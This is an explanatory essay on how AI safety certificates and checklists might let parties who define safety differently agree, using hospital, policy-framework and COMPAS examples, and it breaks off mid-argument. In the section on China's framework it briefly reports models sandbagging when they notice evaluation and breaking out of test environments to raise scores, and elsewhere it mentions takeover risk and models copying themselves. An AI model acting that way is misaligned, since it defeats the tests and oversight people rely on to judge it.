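# Safety certificates and checklists for AI as a basis for agreement between parties who define safety differently

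## What do people disagree about when they disagree on whether an AI system is safe?

An AI safety certificate is a published statement by an identified body that it examined a named AI system, or the organisation behind it, and found that the system or organisation met stated criteria at a stated time. Governments, companies and critics of AI disagree about what "safe" means. Certificates appeal partly because, if each party can check the same certificate for itself, they might all accept the same system while keeping their own definitions. How far certificates can produce such agreement depends on what the parties disagree about.

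When the American company Anthropic launched its model Mythos in 2026, it had judged the risks acceptable, at least for the customers it let in. According to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote shortly before the US-China summit of September 2026 that Mythos and an OpenAI model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, could pose serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. The minister and the company may agree on everything a tester could measure, including that Mythos is very good at finding flaws in software. Chen was asking what that ability means for Chinese networks when a rival country's companies have it, and an American firm's decision to launch need not depend on the answer.

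A party's definition of safety specifies which harms count, to whom, in what use, how much risk is tolerable and what evidence suffices. A checklist is a fixed list of items, each of which an examiner can mark as done or not done. In an audit, an outside party examines whether claims are true and whether the system meets the criteria. An assurance level grades how much confidence the auditor's conclusion deserves, given the access and effort behind it. Conformity assessment is any procedure for showing that a product, process or organisation meets a standard. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Under mutual recognition, one authority accepts certificates issued under another's procedures. Under evidence pass-through, a company building on someone else's component reuses the evidence already produced for that component.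 An "incompletely theorized agreement", the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's term, is agreement on a rule or outcome among people who disagree about the reasons.

### The engineering definition and its gap

Ibrahim Habli, a safety engineer at the University of York, defines AI safety in *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025) as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Most of his profession would recognise this definition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, the international guide for committees that draft safety standards, defines safety in nearly the same way, as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and in this tradition a product is safe when the remaining risk is low enough, even if some harm is still possible.

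Guide 51 defines tolerable risk as the level people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Habli also treats acceptability as a social matter, and writes that an assessor must ask to whom the risk is acceptable, given the benefits and the alternatives. Habli wants the people who bear the risk, or representatives they trust, to take part in that decision. Defining safety as the absence of unacceptable risk therefore still leaves someone to decide which risks are unacceptable, so two engineers can accept the same definition and disagree about whether the same machine is safe.

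### Five places to differ

What goes into the gap comes in five parts:

- the harms counted
- the people protected
- the conditions of use
- the risk threshold, above which the party will not accept the system
- the evidence required

Each of these can vary while the others stay the same. Suppose a hospital wants an AI assistant that reads patients' descriptions of their symptoms and passes urgent cases to a doctor. In a trial with 100,000 patients, it misses 100 emergencies.

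One disagreement is about which harms count. Traditional system safety counts physical injury, then damage to property, and more recently psychological and environmental damage. Some people now add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. Habli keeps physical and psychological harm at the centre and wants assessors to include the others where they are causally relevant to the case. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) go further in one respect in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, where they consider a medical system with built-in biases unsafe. A medical assistant that misses no more emergencies than its rivals but insults some patients could be judged safe under one list of harms and unsafe under another.

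Two parties who count only missed emergencies can still disagree about whether the overall rate is enough. Suppose 5,000 of the patients described their symptoms in a second language and accounted for 50 of the 100 misses. Their miss rate is 1 in 100, while everyone else's is 1 in 1,900. A party that wants to protect patients in general may accept the overall rate of 1 in 1,000, but one that wants to protect each group separately would find that the rate for second-language speakers is ten times higher. Chen's complaint about Mythos is similar, but concerns countries rather than patients.

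People can also disagree about whether a system is safe because they assume different conditions of use. Habli's idea of context includes other software, hardware, the physical surroundings, the people working with the system and the politics around it, including managers who rely on the technology to cover staff shortages. An assistant that is safe when a nurse reviews its decisions may be dangerous at three in the morning when no nurse is there. Hostile users also change the conditions. Lin and colleagues use "safety" only for unintended harm and "security" for resistance to deliberate attack, and they illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, lets the receiver detect accidental corruption, but an adversary can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Protecting against the adversary requires a code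 computed with a secret key. Similarly, a self-driving car can be safe in ordinary traffic but vulnerable to remote hacking, so good evidence that it drives safely is not evidence that it resists attack.

Developers of general-purpose models often decline to name a purpose for them, which Habli thinks weakens any safety evidence gathered before deployment. A group of researchers and practitioners who met in San Francisco in 2024 concluded that safety belongs to the whole system at least as much as to the model inside it. Their proceedings, *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran et al., 2025), compare a general-purpose system to a hammer, which a user can turn into a weapon or drop on a foot. Two parties who picture different users of the same product are therefore judging different things.

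People who agree on all of this can still disagree about the threshold. Say the hospital's nurses, working alone, would have missed 200 of the emergencies. An administrator who compares the assistant with the nurses will accept it, but a regulator whose limit is 1 miss in 10,000 patients will not. Habli warns against treating clinicians' past performance as the main yardstick, since it may be a poor guide in situations nobody has faced before. But a fixed limit can harm patients if refusing the assistant leaves them with something worse.

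Finally, people may disagree about how much evidence is enough. Suppose everyone agrees that the assistant must recommend a dangerous dose no more than once in 1,000 cases, and testers run 300 cases without seeing it happen. If n independent tests produce no failures, the true rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, which here is 1 in 100. To support the agreed limit, the testers would need about 3,000 cases without a failure, and those cases would have to resemble real patients. One party may accept the 300 cases because of how the assistant works, while another may want 3,000, run by people the supplier does not pay.

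### How wide should "safety" be?

Researchers have disagreed most sharply over which harms count. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) defends a broad "Safety Conception", on which a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. Many researchers would agree if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that in practice researchers often rely on two narrower conceptions. The Catastrophic Conception ties safety wholly or mainly to large-scale disasters from future systems, which tends to exclude research on bias, misinformation or privacy. The Engineering Conception treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering and counts only work that uses methods such as hazard identification and risk analysis, which tends to exclude philosophical arguments about whether intelligent agents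 would seek power.

The two philosophers then ask which concept would be best to have, a method called conceptual engineering. They say a good concept should explain why the field's typical projects belong together, and that using it should help reduce harm.

Language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of what was in their training text. Much central safety work, such as interpreting models or making them robust to hostile inputs, applies to present systems as much as to future ones. Separating catastrophic harms from ordinary ones would therefore divide work that addresses both.

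On the second test, they imagine three research communities, each organised around one of the conceptions. The community with the broad concept ranks projects by how much harm they can be expected to prevent. The other two discard some useful projects and knowledgeable experts before comparing them. They also argue that narrow definitions let companies advertise safety while resisting effective regulation. One objection is that catastrophe research would lose out in the broad community. They reply that it would lose only its automatic priority and would still come first if it prevented the most harm.

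The argument is persuasive about who should take part in discussions of AI safety, but it settles less for anyone who hopes to certify a system. Ranking projects by the harm they prevent requires a common scale for weighing a small chance of mass death against widespread discrimination that is already happening, and people who define safety differently do not share one. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also suspect that catastrophe research will not always be the better investment. That is an empirical judgment, and someone who thinks disaster is likely can accept their whole framework and still spend nearly everything on preventing it.

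They exclude questions about legitimate power, and about justice for people whom AI has harmed, from their concept because these are not mainly questions of harm reduction. They note that safety work assumes that an outcome is harmful and that someone can measure whether it occurs. A checklist item depends on the same two assumptions.

### What governments mean by the word

In February 2025 the British government turned its AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The old institute had described its purpose as understanding and mitigating the risks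 of advanced AI. The department told the new one to focus on demonstrable risks in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and on weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems.

Lin and colleagues use "security" to mean protecting an AI system from attackers, whereas the two governments mostly mean protecting the country from what people can do with AI. Some of America still uses the older word, "safety". California's governor published recommendations under the heading of AI safety in November 2026. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would have the state set baseline standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and give officials power to order an emergency shutdown.

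The European Union's AI Act uses another term, "systemic risk", for its heaviest duties on general-purpose models. It defines this as a risk specific to the models' high-impact capabilities that has a significant effect on the EU market. The effect may come from the models' reach or from foreseeable damage to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it must be able to spread at scale along the value chain. The EU's range of harms is wider than Britain's because it includes rights, but it excludes a harm that stays small and local, even if it is unjust.

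China's text is the broadest. TC260, the committee that writes the country's cybersecurity standards, published the third version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. The Chinese word translated as "safety" in the title, *anquan*, is translated as "security" in the committee's own name, so TC260 did not have to choose between the two words as London and Washington did. The framework sorts risks into those inherent in the technology, those arising from its application, and secondary effects on society. These risks include false outputs, algorithmic bias, poisoned training data, errors by robots and attacks by autonomous agents. The framework also describes evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. It refers to reports of models that deliberately performed worse when they noticed they were under evaluation, and of models that broke out of a test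 environment into real systems to raise their scores.

American officials could accept most of the safety risks listed by China's TC260, but not its entry on supply chains, which includes export controls that "certain countries" use to cut off chips, software and tools. The American agency CAISI looks for foreign influence in Chinese models, so each government counts the other's conduct as a hazard.

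The Chinese list also includes political risks. Discussing version 2.0 in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) noted the Communist Party's unwavering focus on "information content". A Korean commentary on version 3.0, OhmyNews' *중국의 섬뜩한 AI 위험 경고, 우리는 무엇을*, identified ideological security, cognitive warfare and respect for national sovereignty as entries with no American counterpart. According to the Hong Kong outlet HK01's *國安部長撰文列舉AI「6大風險」 包括影響政治安全及大規模洩密*, the minister, Chen, also put threats to political security first in his list of six AI risks, followed by cyber-attacks.

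The framework is guidance, though a law professor interviewed in 杭州網's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) called it a ruler that regulators can measure companies against. The analyst Poe Zhao told The Indian Express that the key question under China's binding rules is whether a company offers a generative AI service to the public in mainland China. The evidence used to judge safety also differs. Chinese officials can inspect training data and algorithms, and one of the framework's explainers, quoted in 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), described a mix of company self-assessment, third-party checks and spot checks by regulators. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that outside evaluators work inside the laboratories of companies building the most capable general-purpose models, with continuing access during training. No Chinese rule provides for this, and it remains a proposal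 in the United States.

### Values and facts

Some disagreements about whether an AI system is safe are about values, and others are about facts. Brian Tse, who runs the safety research group Concordia AI, described a disagreement about values when he told reporters that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks and differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised". The likelihood of an AI takeover is a question of fact. Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at CAISI, puts it at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026, *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*). Many people would give a far lower figure, but they may fear a takeover as much as he does. If so, they and Christiano differ only about how the systems will behave, and experiments can change their minds about that.

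Two parties can agree on how likely an AI system is to cause a disaster and still disagree on whether to accept it, because they differ on how bad the disaster would be relative to the system's benefit. Let p be the probability of the disaster, H how bad a party considers it, and B the benefit of using the system, on the same scale as H. The party accepts the system when pH is less than B, or equivalently when p is below B/H. Suppose both parties agree that p is 1%. One thinks the disaster is 50 times as bad as the benefit is good, so its threshold is 2% and it accepts. The other thinks it is 200 times as bad, so its threshold is 0.5% and it refuses. More tests confirming the 1% will not resolve their disagreement, since neither is mistaken about the system.

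Three of the five parts are mostly questions of value: which harms count, whom to protect and where to set the threshold. The other two, use and evidence, mix value with fact. How people will use a system is a question of fact, but which uses its maker should answer for is a question of value. On evidence, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that deciding when it is strong enough depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, so a party that fears the disaster more can reasonably demand more tests. Habli calls risk itself a social construct because so much of what goes into the estimate is hard to measure. That seems too strong for a count of missed emergencies but about right for the probability of a takeover, since there are no past cases to count.

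Evidence can sometimes lead both parties in the example to the same decision, even though it cannot change what either one values. If the developer adds safeguards and good tests then estimate p at 0.1%, which is below both thresholds, both parties accept the system without having agreed on how bad the disaster would be. This works only if both want p to fall. If one party sees the product's purpose as a harm, no value of p will suit them both.

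## How can parties accept the same certificate without sharing a definition of safety?

Two parties who weigh a disaster differently can still accept the same system if tests put the probability of that disaster below both their thresholds. Similar agreements are common in law. In *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement*, Sunstein (1994) asked how a country can have working laws when its people disagree about liberty, equality and property. He answered that they seldom need to settle those disagreements, because they agree on a result and a narrow reason for it.

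People can support the same endangered species law for different reasons. One supporter thinks people have duties to nature itself, another thinks that losing species makes ecosystems unstable, and a third hopes that an obscure plant will yield a medicine. If they had to agree first on why species matter, they might never pass the law.

Sunstein's most detailed case is the US Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines. Some people urged them to rank crimes by how much punishment each deserved, but the members ranked the crimes differently. Others urged them to choose sentences for their deterrent effect, but nobody had data linking small changes in a sentence to the amount of crime. The commission gave up on both theories. It started from the average of past sentences and gave specific reasons wherever it departed from that average.

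Sunstein does not think such an agreement is necessarily good. The commission may have carried forward ignorance or prejudice from the past. Likewise, a company, a regulator and a campaign group may all accept a certificate that suits them while overlooking the same hazard.

Still, he argues that this approach lets busy people decide cases without first settling on a philosophy, and lets the law change as opinions do. People on the losing side also give up less, because they "lose a decision, but not the world". A critic who accepts a certificate for one medical AI assistant has not conceded that its maker's idea of safety is right, and she can argue from her own idea when the next system is assessed.

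### Agreeing on principles instead

People can also agree on a principle and leave the particulars open. American legislators have created agencies by agreeing that regulation must be "feasible" or provide "a margin of safety", leaving officials who took no part in the bargain to work out what the words meant. Sunstein calls such agreements incompletely specified and counts them as a kind of incompletely theorized agreement.

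In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the philosopher John Rawls made what he called an overlapping consensus central to his account of a stable democracy. In such a consensus, people with different religions and philosophies endorse the same principles of justice, each for reasons from their own outlook. Sunstein acknowledges that his own idea is similar. He says Rawls was more interested in how people can agree on abstractions when they disagree about particular cases, while he himself is more interested in the reverse.

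Whether parties agree on a principle or only on a test matters when a new case turns up. Suppose a regulator and a patients' group agree only that a hospital's AI assistant must get through 3,000 test cases without recommending a dangerous dose. If the maker then lets the assistant order drugs directly, that agreement doesn't help the two groups decide what to test. If they had agreed that the assistant must never expose a patient to more risk than a competent nurse would, they could use that principle to design a new test, though they would probably argue about what the test should be.

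Rawls also distinguished an overlapping consensus from a modus vivendi, a truce that each side keeps only while the balance of power makes it worthwhile. He expected an overlapping consensus to survive a shift in power because each side believes in its principles. A certificate that parties accept for unrelated reasons seems to fall between the two. Each party wants the tests but may drop out once its reason for wanting them is gone.

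### The idea in AI policy

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, applied Sunstein's idea to AI. Some researchers worry mostly about present harms, such as biased algorithms and surveillance, while others worry mostly about much more capable future systems. Stix and Maas proposed that the two camps cooperate on particular policies without settling their deeper dispute. They argued that this makes sense when the dispute is unlikely to end soon and the practical problem is urgent.

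One example from Stix and Maas is the norms for publishing AI research that someone could misuse. One camp might want more caution because criminals could exploit a new technique or use it to spread misinformation, and the other because openness could become dangerous as AI grows more capable. Stix and Maas also expected common ground on military AI, disinformation, and protecting citizens from hidden manipulation by the authorities.

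The case for a united field rests partly on history. Scientists who opposed missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to a shared set of policy goals and helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. Nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and arguably lost influence. With so few cases, nobody can tell how much unity mattered, but officials plausibly find a divided field easier to ignore.

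Stix and Maas saw three weaknesses in their own proposal. Because the parties never examine why they agree, nobody knows which new question will break the agreement. Agreeing early may also cut short a debate that would have led both camps to a better policy. Finally, the parties may end up agreeing on very little, such as the statement "AI developers should ensure responsible AI development", which almost anyone can sign. They contrast this with a certification scheme that names its safety tests, which gives people something definite to accept or refuse.

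### When can a party rely on a certificate?

A definite certificate is useful to a party that can get from what it establishes to the party's own idea of safety. Call the property that the certificate establishes P. Call party i's definition of safety Sᵢ, and its background assumptions Aᵢ. These are the things it already believes about the system, the people using it and the place where they use it. Party i can rely on the certificate when P and Aᵢ together imply Sᵢ:

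P and Aᵢ ⇒ Sᵢ

Each party can accept P if P and the party's own assumptions together imply its own definition of safety, Sᵢ, regardless of how the other parties define safety. A hundred parties could therefore have a hundred definitions and all accept the same P, as long as each has assumptions that connect P to its definition. In practice the implication is rarely strict, and a party will accept P if it makes Sᵢ likely enough.

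A party can also be wrong about whether a certificate meets its own definition of safety. A hospital manager might accept a certified AI assistant because she assumes that a nurse reviews every answer. If the nurses are too busy to do so, the certificate is still true, but the manager is wrong to rely on it. Checking the certificate again would not reveal the mistake. Each party should therefore write down its assumptions as well as its definition, so that others can check both.

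The condition must require P to be consistent with each party's assumptions, because in logic a contradiction implies everything. If a regulator assumes that no language model can calculate doses, and a certificate shows that this one can, then P and the regulator's assumptions formally imply any definition of safety. The regulator should then revise the assumptions rather than conclude that the model is safe. The condition also takes P as true, which a party that distrusts the certificate's issuer may not accept.

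### A worked example

Testers give the hospital's assistant 3,000 independent cases that resemble its real patients, and it never recommends a dangerous dose. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1 in 1,000 and smaller when p is higher. So the testers can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 1 in 1,000. For any large number of trials n with no failures, the 95% upper bound is about 3/n, because (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn) and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

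The hospital's research team wants to run a small, closely supervised pilot and tolerates a failure rate of 1 in 100, so it easily accepts the result. The hospital's safety board tolerates 1 in 1,000 and only just accepts it. A national regulator expects the assistant to handle millions of prescriptions and tolerates 1 in 100,000, so it would need about 300,000 trials without a failure. If a doctor spent five minutes grading each answer, that would take 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work. A patients' group worries about the assistant revealing medical records. Nobody tested for that, so the group learns nothing from the 3,000 cases, and running 300,000 of the same kind wouldn't help.

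The board's acceptance is fragile. If the assistant had failed once in the 3,000 cases, the 95% bound would have risen to about 1 in 630, and the board would have refused while the research team still accepted. The board would also refuse if it wanted 99% confidence, because the bound would be about 1 in 650. If the testers had written 300 cases and reworded each one ten times, the evidence might count as little more than 300 independent trials, and only the research team could accept.

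The regulator may be able to avoid 14 years of grading. Suppose a pharmacist checks every prescription and catches 99 out of 100 dangerous doses. If at most 1 recommendation in 1,000 is dangerous, then at most 1 patient in 100,000 receives a dangerous dose. The original certificate is now enough, with the same evidence and the same definition of safety, because the regulator has added an assumption about the pharmacist to Aᵢ.

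That assumption deserves as much scrutiny as the tests. The multiplication is valid only if the pharmacist catches the assistant's mistakes as reliably as anyone else's. A language model's mistakes tend to sound reasonable, and a tired pharmacist may approve them.

### Three ways to satisfy several parties

The most direct way to satisfy all the parties is to certify everything that any of them requires. P then contains every Sᵢ, and nobody has to assume anything further. For the hospital this would mean 300,000 clean trials plus a test for leaked records. The research team, which needed only 300 trials, would have to wait for a study a thousand times larger. Adding parties can only make the list longer or stricter, and the approach fails if two parties have incompatible definitions.

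*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores twelve AI companies' safety frameworks, their published policies for managing catastrophic risks, against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 54%, which gives some idea of how far combining their frameworks would go.

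Each practice in the imaginary best framework comes from something a company has already put in writing, which is encouraging. But even all of these practices together would meet only about half of the researchers' criteria. The researchers also scored what companies had written rather than what they did, so a real combination might achieve less.

A second approach is to publish one body of evidence and let each party apply its own threshold, as the four parties did with the 3,000 trials. This works only if the certificate reports numbers. If it had reported only that the assistant "passed" at a threshold of 1 in 100, the research team would have been satisfied, but the safety board could not have told whether its own limit was met. Reporting "no failures in 3,000 cases" takes no more work and lets both check their limits. A firm that builds a product on someone else's model could reuse the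 same record.

In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set thresholds for dangerous capabilities and tied stricter safeguards to each. It hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act as well. Anthropic (2026) reported that this had mostly not happened, because it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing was not strong evidence that the risk was high either. The company also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

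Vague evidence can still help parties with very high or very low risk thresholds. If the evidence shows only that a risk lies between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50, a party that tolerates 1 in 20 can accept, and one that tolerates only 1 in 100,000 can refuse. Parties with thresholds inside that range have to wait for better evidence or guess.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports on its models' capabilities, the ways they might cause harm and the safeguards in place. In principle, a reader can use these reports without sharing Anthropic's view of what is acceptable. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, welcome the reports but point out that the company still judges its own progress and decides what to redact, and that independent review is required only under narrow conditions. Outsiders can therefore apply their own thresholds only to the evidence Anthropic chooses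 to publish.

The third approach is the closest to Sunstein's. The parties agree on checklist items for different reasons, and they don't have to persuade each other. For example, a government and a researcher might both want secure storage for a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The government might fear foreign spies, while the researcher might fear that the model could copy itself elsewhere.

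In September 2026, President Trump and executives of six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies agreed to set up internal controls on their most capable models, an internal team to check the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee these measures. Trump said that AI firms should police themselves. Anthropic, one of the signatories, had said earlier that year that government engagement on AI safety was necessary. An outside audit may appeal to supporters of self-policing as an alternative to regulation, and to supporters of government engagement as a step towards it.

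Agreement on the White House's AI safety accord was easier because its items promise so little to outsiders. According to PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign White House's Safety Pact With No Penalties Attached*, the companies do not have to publish their audit results. If a company follows the accord, outsiders learn only that an auditor examined its controls. They could conclude "safe" from that only by assuming that the auditor was competent and that the company fixed whatever the auditor found.

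LaCasse's *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* reported in December 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others had signed ten "Dumfries House Principles", which aim at a human-centred approach to AI. That aim is so vague that an examiner would have to decide what it meant before marking it as done or not done.

### The Seoul commitments

An earlier list of commitments deliberately let each signatory decide how much risk was too much. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Others joined later, bringing the total to twenty. Each promised to assess the risks of its most capable models, set thresholds beyond which severe risks would be "intolerable", and publish a safety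 framework before the next summit, in France. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

The companies could define their thresholds by a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people would use the model. They had to explain how they chose the thresholds, and it had to be possible to assess whether a model had crossed one. At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work together on common thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

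The Seoul list therefore mixes two kinds of agreement. "Publish a framework" is a checklist item, and an outsider can see whether a company has done it. "Set a threshold for intolerable risk" is closer to "provide a margin of safety", an agreed phrase that someone must define later. Congress left the definition to officials, while the Seoul commitments left it to the companies, which were to take advice from governments "as appropriate".

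Even checking whether a signatory had published a framework took some judgment. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reports that eight of the twenty signatories had not, including all three Chinese ones. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list kept by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, names six: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute. It describes IBM and Samsung separately. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. The two counts match if the first includes IBM and Samsung among the eight.

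Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks, which did especially badly on thresholds. All twelve got less than 25% for defining how much risk the company would tolerate. They often used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Several companies also measured their risk relative to competitors, so they could all lower their standards together without any of them exceeding its own threshold.

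The promise not to deploy has weakened too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covering evidence up to June 2026, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause if they approached their limits. The institute is a campaigning organisation, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of its reviewers are prominent critics of the industry. But the evidence about Anthropic does not depend on their judgement, because the company announced the change itself. Its policy had implied that it would stop developing and deploying models if it could not keep the risks acceptable. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped this and moved several of the strictest safeguards into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible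 Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July still keeps those recommendations separate.

Anthropic argued that if it stopped alone, less careful developers would take the lead. According to Williams and Freund, it also saw a bad incentive in the old policy. Crossing a threshold would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had crossed one. Any scheme in which a company both sets its threshold and decides when it has reached it has this problem. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but later warmed to it, because they thought the Risk Reports and a new public list of safety goals helped make up for what the company had dropped. They still think the world would have learned more from a pause than from a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk.

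The Seoul text lets companies change their approach if they publicly explain why, and Anthropic did explain. It is less clear whether this allows a company to give up the promise not to deploy. Calling that promise merely an "approach" would be a stretch, because it gave the thresholds their force.

Five companies, including Meta and xAI, published or updated fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no published framework, and the institute was still urging Mistral to publish a full one. California now requires large developers to publish frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for violating their own. Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation remains unclear, and it is still hard to show that a company has broken a vague threshold.

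Mistral, which received a failing grade from the institute, told Axios that the index penalises companies that release their models' weights. It said that its customers can add whatever safety controls their situation requires, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding what is safe for everyone. Releasing weights takes the shared-evidence approach about as far as it can go, since anyone with the skill and the computers can run their own tests. But people other than Mistral's customers are also at risk, and someone who fears that criminals will remove the safeguards is unlikely to be reassured by access that the criminals have too.

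### Is testing meaningless without an agreed standard?

David Manheim, a policy researcher, would object to much of this. In *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, he argues that verifying a system means checking it against requirements that it could fail to meet. Engineers can rate a metal rod to hold a certain load for a certain time within a range of temperatures, and the rod fails if it bends too far. Nobody has written such a specification for language models, and people keep finding new ways for them to go wrong. Manheim considers it meaningless to verify that a model is safe until there is a standard, ideally one that people agree is sufficient for a specific application.

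One reader of his essay pointed out that a rod is exactly as strong whether or not anyone has written a standard for it. Manheim agreed, but said he was concerned with what people can claim to know. Another reader noted that outside testers had tried and failed to get the language model GPT-4 to do certain dangerous things, and argued that this was some evidence that getting it to do them is hard. Manheim replied that if people can recognise some kinds of danger, they have some idea of what "unsafe" would be. He ended up defending the narrower claim that nobody can call a system safe in a particular way without being able to say what being unsafe in that way would look like.

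The narrower claim seems right, and it does not require the parties to share a standard. The 3,000 hospital cases were meaningful because a dangerous dose would have counted as a failure and the testers would have seen it. The research team, the safety board and the regulator each had their own limit, but they needed to share a description of the test and of what counted as failing it. Manheim's objection does apply to a company that promises to keep "severe" risks "acceptable" and never says what would break the promise.

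His rod also suggests an easier goal than agreeing on what makes AI safe in general. Engineers certify a rod for a particular use, and the same rod can pass for one temperature range and fail for another. Parties might likewise agree on a standard for an assistant that sorts patients in one kind of hospital, with a nurse on duty, while disagreeing about almost every other use of the underlying model. They would have to start again for each new use, so a pharmacy chain with no nurses could not rely on the hospital's certificate.

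Even for a single use, people still have to judge whether a standard is reasonable. One of Manheim's readers observed that a rod that meets the standard for a car part is safe in the car only if the standard is reasonable, and that any attempt to define "reasonable" eventually relies on common sense. In the acceptance condition, the belief that the standard is reasonable is one of each party's background assumptions. The regulator and the patients' group could help write the same standard, see the same assistant meet it, and still disagree about whether meeting it is enough.

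## When can no certificate satisfy both sides?

The regulator and the patients' group may never agree on how many dangerous doses are too many, but both want fewer of them. When parties differ only in strictness, testers can work to the stricter limit. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes a scale called Safety Integrity Levels, which safety engineers already use to grade some equipment. Level 1 equipment may fail 1% to 10% of the times it is needed, and level 4 equipment no more than 0.01%, so a buyer who needs level 1 can accept a level 4 certificate.

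Making a certificate stricter won't satisfy both parties when any system that passes one party's test must fail the other's. In that case, a true certificate can't give both parties grounds to call the same system safe unless one of them is assuming something false.

Contradictions between two sides' safety requirements are usually hard to prove, because someone can always hope that a better system will satisfy everyone. The best-proved case comes from a dispute over fairness, which broader definitions of safety include.

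### Two tests of a fair score

COMPAS, made by the company Northpointe, scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that it was biased against black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Among people who did reoffend, it had rated black defendants low risk only about half as often as white defendants. Northpointe replied that a high-risk rating meant the same thing for both groups, since similar shares of the black and white defendants rated high risk went on to reoffend.

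Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, examined ProPublica's data on 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida. Both sides had their numbers right. The explanation needs four quantities, each measured separately for each group:

- p, the base rate: the share of the group who reoffend
- PPV, the positive predictive value: of the people whom the score rates high risk, the share who reoffend
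- FPR, the false positive rate: of the people who do not reoffend, the share whom the score rates high risk
- FNR, the false negative rate: of the people who do reoffend, the share whom the score rates low risk

Northpointe's test, called predictive parity, requires equal PPVs. ProPublica's, called error rate balance, requires equal FPRs and equal FNRs. In a group of N people, Np reoffend, and the score correctly flags Np(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing the number of wrong flags by the N(1 − p) people who do not reoffend gives

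FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose a score has a positive predictive value (PPV) of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.3 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the score flags 350 of them. Those 350 must be 60% of everyone it flags, so it also flags about 233 of the 500 people who don't reoffend, or 47%. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The score flags 210 of them, along with 140 of the 700 who don't reoffend, or 20%. The score passes Northpointe's test because its PPV is the same in both groups, but it fails ProPublica's because its false positive rates differ.

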